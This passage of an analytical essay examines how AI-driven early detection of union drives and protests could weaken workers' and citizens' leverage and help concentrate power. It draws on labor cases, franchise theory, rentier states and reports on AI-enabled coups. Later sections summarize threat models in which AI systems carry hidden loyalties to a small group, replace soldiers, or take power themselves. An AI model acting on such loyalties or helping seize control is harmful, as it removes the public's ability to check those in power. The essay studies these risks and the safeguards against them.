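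A better test would survey union members in similar jobs, compare those who have a monitoring clause in their contracts with those who don't, and check their answers against the employer's records. The survey would also have to cover whether workers felt freer to talk to one another, because a clause can make monitoring more visible without making it less frightening.

The larger weakness is that workers get a contract only after they have organized, so a clause cannot protect the first four or five people to organize. None of the gains that Unifor lists at Delta restricts Atlas, although assigning holiday shifts by seniority removes one way for managers to punish union supporters.

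A neutrality agreement, in which an employer promises not to oppose a union, can protect people earlier. Microsoft signed one with the Communications Workers of America in 2022, while seeking regulators' approval to buy the game company Activision Blizzard. Well over a thousand video game workers at Microsoft have since unionized without opposition from management. Such an agreement gives workers much less reason to hide their organizing and their employer much less reason to predict it. But Microsoft had an unusual reason to want the union's goodwill, and few employers will sign a neutrality agreement without such a reason.

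### Asking to see the data

Workers in Europe and Britain can ask an employer for the personal data it holds about them. California has given employees of larger companies a similar right since 2023, and its privacy law covers inferences about a person's attitudes and predispositions. A Californian whose employer had scored her likelihood of joining a union could therefore request the score, though the company could try to withhold the scoring method.

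This right has helped workers who were on a list. After the 2009 raid on the Consulting Association, British construction workers could ask the data protection regulator whether the association had kept a card on them. Hundreds used their cards to sue, and in 2016 the construction companies apologized and paid compensation. In 2023, after more than two years of litigation, an Amsterdam appeals court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to give drivers the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on them.

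Data requests would reveal much less about Atlas, which scores buildings. Making a request can also be risky. If five workers in a firm of 100 request their data in the same week, the employer can look into those five, but if 60 do, the requests reveal little. A union can organize the requests and pool the answers, but to do this it already needs many workers who are willing to be identified.

Citizens usually have weaker rights against the police, who can refuse to disclose records if doing so would harm an investigation. East Germans could read their Stasi files only after the regime fell.

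### Organizers' own data and AI

Unions can use prediction too, and their task is in one way easier than the employer's because union supporters are more common than union drives. Nearly half of American workers say they would join a union, while about 2 percent of sites might see a drive in a year. Suppose a union's model correctly flags 80 percent of supporters and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. If half the workforce supports a union, 89 percent of the people it flags will be supporters. With the same error rates, only 14 percent of the sites an employer's model flags would have a drive coming.

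Organizers' choice of whom to approach matters most in the first conversations. Suppose each opponent they approach has a one in five chance of telling a manager. If they approach ten colleagues at random, there is a 65 percent chance that somebody tells. If they approach ten whom the model flagged, the chance falls to 20 percent. But organizers rarely have the data to build such a model, and a worker who has eaten lunch with the same people for three years may judge them as well as a model would.

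Pooled data can also show workers a shared grievance that none of them could have identified from their own pay alone. In 2020, workers for the delivery company Shipt sent screenshots of their pay to an automated text-message service built by Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT. Shipt had changed its pay formula, and the screenshots showed that about 40 percent of the workers in the sample were earning at least 10 percent less.

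Language models could now help a small group with work that used to require union staff or a lawyer, such as translating leaflets, summarizing an employer's policies and drafting a legal complaint. There is little evidence yet on whether this helps unions win more organizing drives. Using them this way also creates a new risk, because a file that rates every colleague's support for the union is what a labor spy would have wanted. Such a file is safer if organizers control who can open it and keep it out of AI tools that their employer provides.

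### Lawsuits and the press

Legal disputes have revealed more about Amazon's methods than any disclosure law. The Atlas documents became public through Unifor's complaint, and the messages about padding the payroll came out in the certification case. Companies often try to keep such evidence secret. In an earlier Ontario dispute over delivery drivers, Amazon asked to seal hundreds of pages. The news outlet The Logic challenged the request, and nine months later the labor board ordered Amazon to hand over most of the records (McIntyre, 2022, *Highlights from The Logic’s investigative story on Amazon’s fight*).

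Published documents can help organizers. Press suggests that the Teamsters use Amazon's list to decide where to organize, since it shows what workers at each site complained about. According to the documents, comments on Amazon's feedback system were mostly negative in every region it tracked, and in 60 percent of North American regions the leading topic was treatment by process assistants, the hourly staff who help supervise workers. A worker who thought she was alone in resenting how they treated her could learn that workers in much of the continent had the same complaint. Publishing an employer's measurements of hidden discontent could therefore make people more willing to act.

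But disclosure usually comes late. The Atlas data was about two years old when journalists described it, and in warehouses with high turnover, many of the people who had complained would have left by then. Disclosure also depends on somebody bringing a case, which workers at a site with no union drive have little reason to do.

### Does AI help both sides equally?

Some people expect AI to leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, because workers and protesters can use it too. The best argument for this view is that AI is most valuable to people who could not afford expert help before. In 2015, Amazon already had lawyers and data analysts, but five warehouse workers with a legal question did not.

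Even with equal access, the technology could help one side more than the other. In Dragu and Lupu's model, improving it for both sides eventually makes the government safer, because the government can stop people before they have organized. The two sides also start with different information. Amazon has records from every site and knows which ones organized in the past. Its workers know which coworkers they trust, mainly at their own site, and Amazon would find that hard to learn from its records.

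Employers can also keep their response secret for longer. A manager can change a shift or turn down a transfer without explaining why, whereas a union eventually has to collect cards, hold a vote or call a strike. Governments have a similar advantage over protesters, who must appear in public to have much effect.

The consequences of mistakes are even more unequal. If Amazon sends a manager to a warehouse where nobody was planning to organize, it wastes a few hundred dollars. An organizer who confides in the wrong colleague may lose her job, and a protester in China who makes the same mistake may go to prison. When an employer dismisses a worker because of a false alarm, she again bears most of the loss, unless she learns of the forecast and can prove that it caused her dismissal.

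## Could early detection help concentrate power?

People who run a company or a country need others to load ships, pay taxes, process forms and carry guns, so they have to bargain when thousands refuse together. AI could make it easier to detect people coordinating a refusal. It could also do some of the work, so that a refusal would harm those in charge less.

If both happened across a whole economy, a small group might be able to rule without much cooperation from anyone else. That would be a concentration of power, meaning a lasting shift of control over economic or political decisions to a small group.

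### Leverage as a chance times a loss

Suppose a dock strike would cost shipping companies $40 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that the dockworkers manage to organize one. Their leverage is

leverage = chance that joint action forms × loss it would cause

or 0.5 × 40 = 20. The companies should be willing to pay up to $20 million to be rid of the risk. If software lets them break up half of all strikes before they begin, the chance falls to 0.25 and the leverage to 10. If automated cranes also halve the cost of a strike, the leverage falls to 5.

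This calculation treats the chance of a strike and the loss it would cause as independent, but each can affect the other. If a strike would cost the companies only $20 million, the dockworkers can expect a smaller settlement for the same lost wages, so fewer will join. If that lowers the chance from 0.25 to 0.15, their leverage is 3 instead of 5. But companies with less to lose also have less reason to pay for detection. If they cancel the software and the chance returns to 0.5, the dockworkers' leverage returns to 10.

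Detection may also stop the most costly strikes first. Suppose the dockworkers attempt a local strike costing $20 million half the time and a national one costing $60 million the other half, and either attempt succeeds half the time. Their average leverage is still $20 million. A national strike takes far more people and preparation, so suppose the software always stops it but never stops a local one. Half as many strikes go ahead as before, but average leverage falls to $5 million because only the local strikes are left.

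Job losses could even make joint action more likely outside the workplace. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that poor people without political rights can best threaten a revolution when they have little to lose from one, as in a recession. People who have lost their jobs to AI cannot strike, but they have no wages to lose by joining a protest.

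### Why elites gave up some of their power

Acemoglu and Robinson also have the best-known theory of how the threat of joint action can change who rules. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they ask why a rich elite would give votes to people who were likely to tax it. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901.

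Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extended the vote because it feared a revolution and could not prevent one with promises. Suppose poor people can credibly threaten to revolt in one year out of ten, and the elite offers each of them $100 a year. The poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so after the first year the offer is worth only about $10 a year on average. If a revolt would gain each of them $50 a year, they will revolt unless the elite gives them something harder to take back, such as the vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this "commitment problem" when explaining the Nobel prize in economics that Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year.

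If poor people could threaten a revolt in eight years out of ten, the same offer would be worth about $80 a year, and they would accept it. A frequent threat can therefore make democracy less likely by making the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected the proposition behind this result, so the exact conditions for it should not carry much weight.

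By the same logic, detection that stopped most revolts but not all would make the elite's promises less believable, so the elite might have to offer the vote in the rare year when a threat got through. If detection stopped every revolt, the elite would never have to offer anything.

We cannot use the theory to estimate how far detection would reduce the threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson treat all poor people as a single player, and say in a footnote that they ignore the possibility that each person stays at home because he expects the others to. Early detection makes that problem worse. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that an attempted revolution always succeeds and that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted.

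The historical evidence is mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, but that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform.

### Rulers who do not need workers

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. Economists call those that live on rents from a resource such as oil rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position. In Drago and Laine's view, powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organizations' hold on power, for example by voting or revolting. If AI earned the money instead, that threat would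 be the only reason left to look after people.

Two oil states show how much this threat can matter. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had been under the same autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think such rulers base welfare spending on the threats they see to their rule. The sultan of Oman came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion.

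Omanis therefore gained a great deal even though their ruler hardly needed their taxes. If the threat of rebellion explains these gains, early detection could be more dangerous than automation for people in such a state, because it would remove the only leverage they still had. Two countries are weak evidence, though, and the two rulers differed in many other ways.

*Position* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI and recommends passing the tax early, while governments still need their citizens enough to want to share the money with them. The paper wrongly lists Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but its main argument doesn't depend on this example.

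Norway is the most encouraging case. It earns about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that an established democracy could survive a large fall in the value of its citizens' work. They argue, however, that AI would go further than oil, because it could also replace soldiers and officials, whom even an oil state needs.

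*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument, except that no one has to plan the outcome. Competition with their rivals would push companies to replace workers and governments to automate offices and armies. Unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI instead of their members. Governments would rely less on income taxes and might learn to "predict and shut down civil unrest before it can exert meaningful pressure". In Drago and Laine's account, power goes mostly to the people who control AI. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that it could pass to AI systems, with no human group in control.

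They warn that taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds could protect people's incomes without protecting their influence. If people lived on payments from the state, the state would have leverage over them, and they would have little over the state.

Their account is an argument about incentives, and the part about predicting unrest is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like theirs for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. This objection is stronger against the final stage of their scenario, where humans have almost no influence, than against a partial loss of leverage, which would require much less progress.

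### Coups and lists of the disloyal

A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes how. People who want to seize a government today need many soldiers and officials to help them or at least stand aside, but AI systems could do the work of those people instead. The report considers three ways this might happen: leaders could make military and government AI loyal to them personally, somebody could secretly build loyalty to a small group into systems that other people use, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

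Spotting protesters early is a small part of this scenario. The central danger is that AI systems replace soldiers, who could have refused orders. The proposed safeguards therefore focus on the AI systems, and include checking them for hidden loyalties, requiring them to obey the law, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones.

Early detection matters much more in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. By reading billions of conversations, it could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". He also thinks autocrats are limited now because they rely on people, some of whom will not carry out the cruelest orders.

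Amodei doubts that American law would prevent such surveillance at home. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution. It has had little reason to do so because nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, and possibly a constitutional amendment.

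He also applies the argument to wealth. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that it may stop working if that need disappears. In the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US economic output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote.

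Amodei has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions, because he wants democratic governments to use AI for defense and intelligence, and his company sells it to them. But he also names AI companies among the groups that might abuse their power. Fortune (2026) reports that he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

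### Is AI replacing workers yet?

The loss of leverage through automation is still mostly a prediction. The best recent US figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed the payroll records of millions of workers through June 2026. It found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by about 10 percent in the least exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

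AI may not have caused all of this. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners less worth hiring. These factors explain the start of the decline better than they explain why the gap has kept growing. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found the same pattern by age and concluded that AI had raised overall unemployment only slightly so far.

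However, employment is an imperfect measure of leverage. Suppose the firm of 100 workers, where a strike would cost $4,000 a day, buys AI that could do half of the work in an emergency, but keeps everyone on because they still do it better. A strike would now cost $2,000 a day, but the employment figures would be the same as before. To measure the change, researchers would need to know what share of their output companies maintain during strikes, and whether that share is rising.

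Partial automation can also give some workers more leverage. If machines took over most of the firm's work and ten technicians kept them running, those ten might still cost the firm $4,000 a day by walking out, or $400 per technician. They could also organize over a single lunch, leaving little for software to detect. But the firm could afford to pay ten people very well, and the 90 workers who had left would not benefit. AI may shift leverage from most workers to a few for a while before taking it away from everyone.

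### What stands in the way

Competition between employers protects workers even when they cannot organize. Software engineers in Silicon Valley won high salaries, free meals and laundry service without a union, because companies needed them and they could easily leave. But this protection lasts only while employers need people, and competition also pushes companies to adopt cheaper AI. A better job offer also doesn't give anyone a say in how the country is run.

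Competition between AI developers could help too. Drago and Laine expect several companies and countries to have advanced AI, with none far ahead, which would make it harder for one group to dominate the rest. But they could all still sell detection software to employers and police forces. As Amodei points out, several rival powers could each repress their own people.

Elites also disagree with one another, and the losing side may look for allies among ordinary people. One rival explanation for the spread of the vote is that elite factions wanted more supporters. In Britain, a Conservative government passed the voting reform of 1867 partly to outdo the Liberals. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such competition contributed, but think the threat of revolution mattered more in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The more elites extended the vote for their own advantage, the less ordinary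 people's influence depended on revolt, and the less damage early detection of revolts would do. However, a ruler who can read everyone's messages can also watch ministers and generals.

Elections are probably the strongest objection to the whole argument, because a country where AI did all the work could still have them. Retired people cannot strike, yet American politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions because so many retirees vote. Voting also needs much less coordination than a strike. A voter does not have to know what others will do, nobody can fire her for how she voted if the ballot is secret, and her vote counts as much as an engineer's or a billionaire's.

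But somebody has to enforce the result. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said the lawmakers had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

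Early detection would have helped Yoon little, because the crowd formed within hours of a public announcement. Troops who never hesitated might have helped him a great deal. The case therefore supports Davidson and colleagues' worry about automated armies more than the worry about surveillance. It also shows that courts and elections depend on people willing to defend them at the critical moment.

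Early detection could also benefit the public. A government that noticed anger over a failing hospital before anyone marched could fix the hospital, and nobody would have to risk arrest to be heard. This could especially help people who are too poor or scattered to organize. Whether they benefit depends on what the government has to fear. Chinese counties with better surveillance spent more on security and less on welfare than they otherwise would have. A government that has to win the next election has a better reason to fix the hospital, particularly if it publishes the complaints so that voters can judge its response.

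### From lower pay to lasting control

Workers can lose pay without losing political control. The share of American workers in unions has halved since 1983, and the loss of bargaining power has probably lowered wages, yet voters have replaced the party in the White House many times since then. Workers can also regain lost pay if employers run short of labor or a new government strengthens labor law.

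Weaker bargaining would become a lasting concentration of power only if at least four more things happened. The loss would have to spread from some workplaces to most of the economy, so that people could not move to better jobs. Those who gained would have to use their money to control laws, courts or elections. They would have to stop depending on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who might refuse to cooperate. And the rest of the population would have to be unable to undo any of this later.

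If each of these four steps had a 50 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. But the steps are likely to reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can use economic power to shape policy, and that favorable policy makes them richer still. If the first step still had a 50 percent chance, but each later step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 17 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

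Early detection most directly affects whether people could undo a concentration of power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophes that humanity can recover from and those it cannot, and places a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the second category. Suppose citizens have a 10 percent chance each year of forcing a small ruling group to give up control. The group then has a 12 percent chance of still being in power after 20 years. If early detection cuts the citizens' yearly chance to 1 percent, the group has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years, and its average time in power rises from about a decade to about a century.

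Surveillance could therefore affect how long a small group keeps power much more than whether it gets power. Even so, 1 percent a year may be too pessimistic. Rulers lose wars or die, and their heirs quarrel, and detecting protests early would not prevent any of this.
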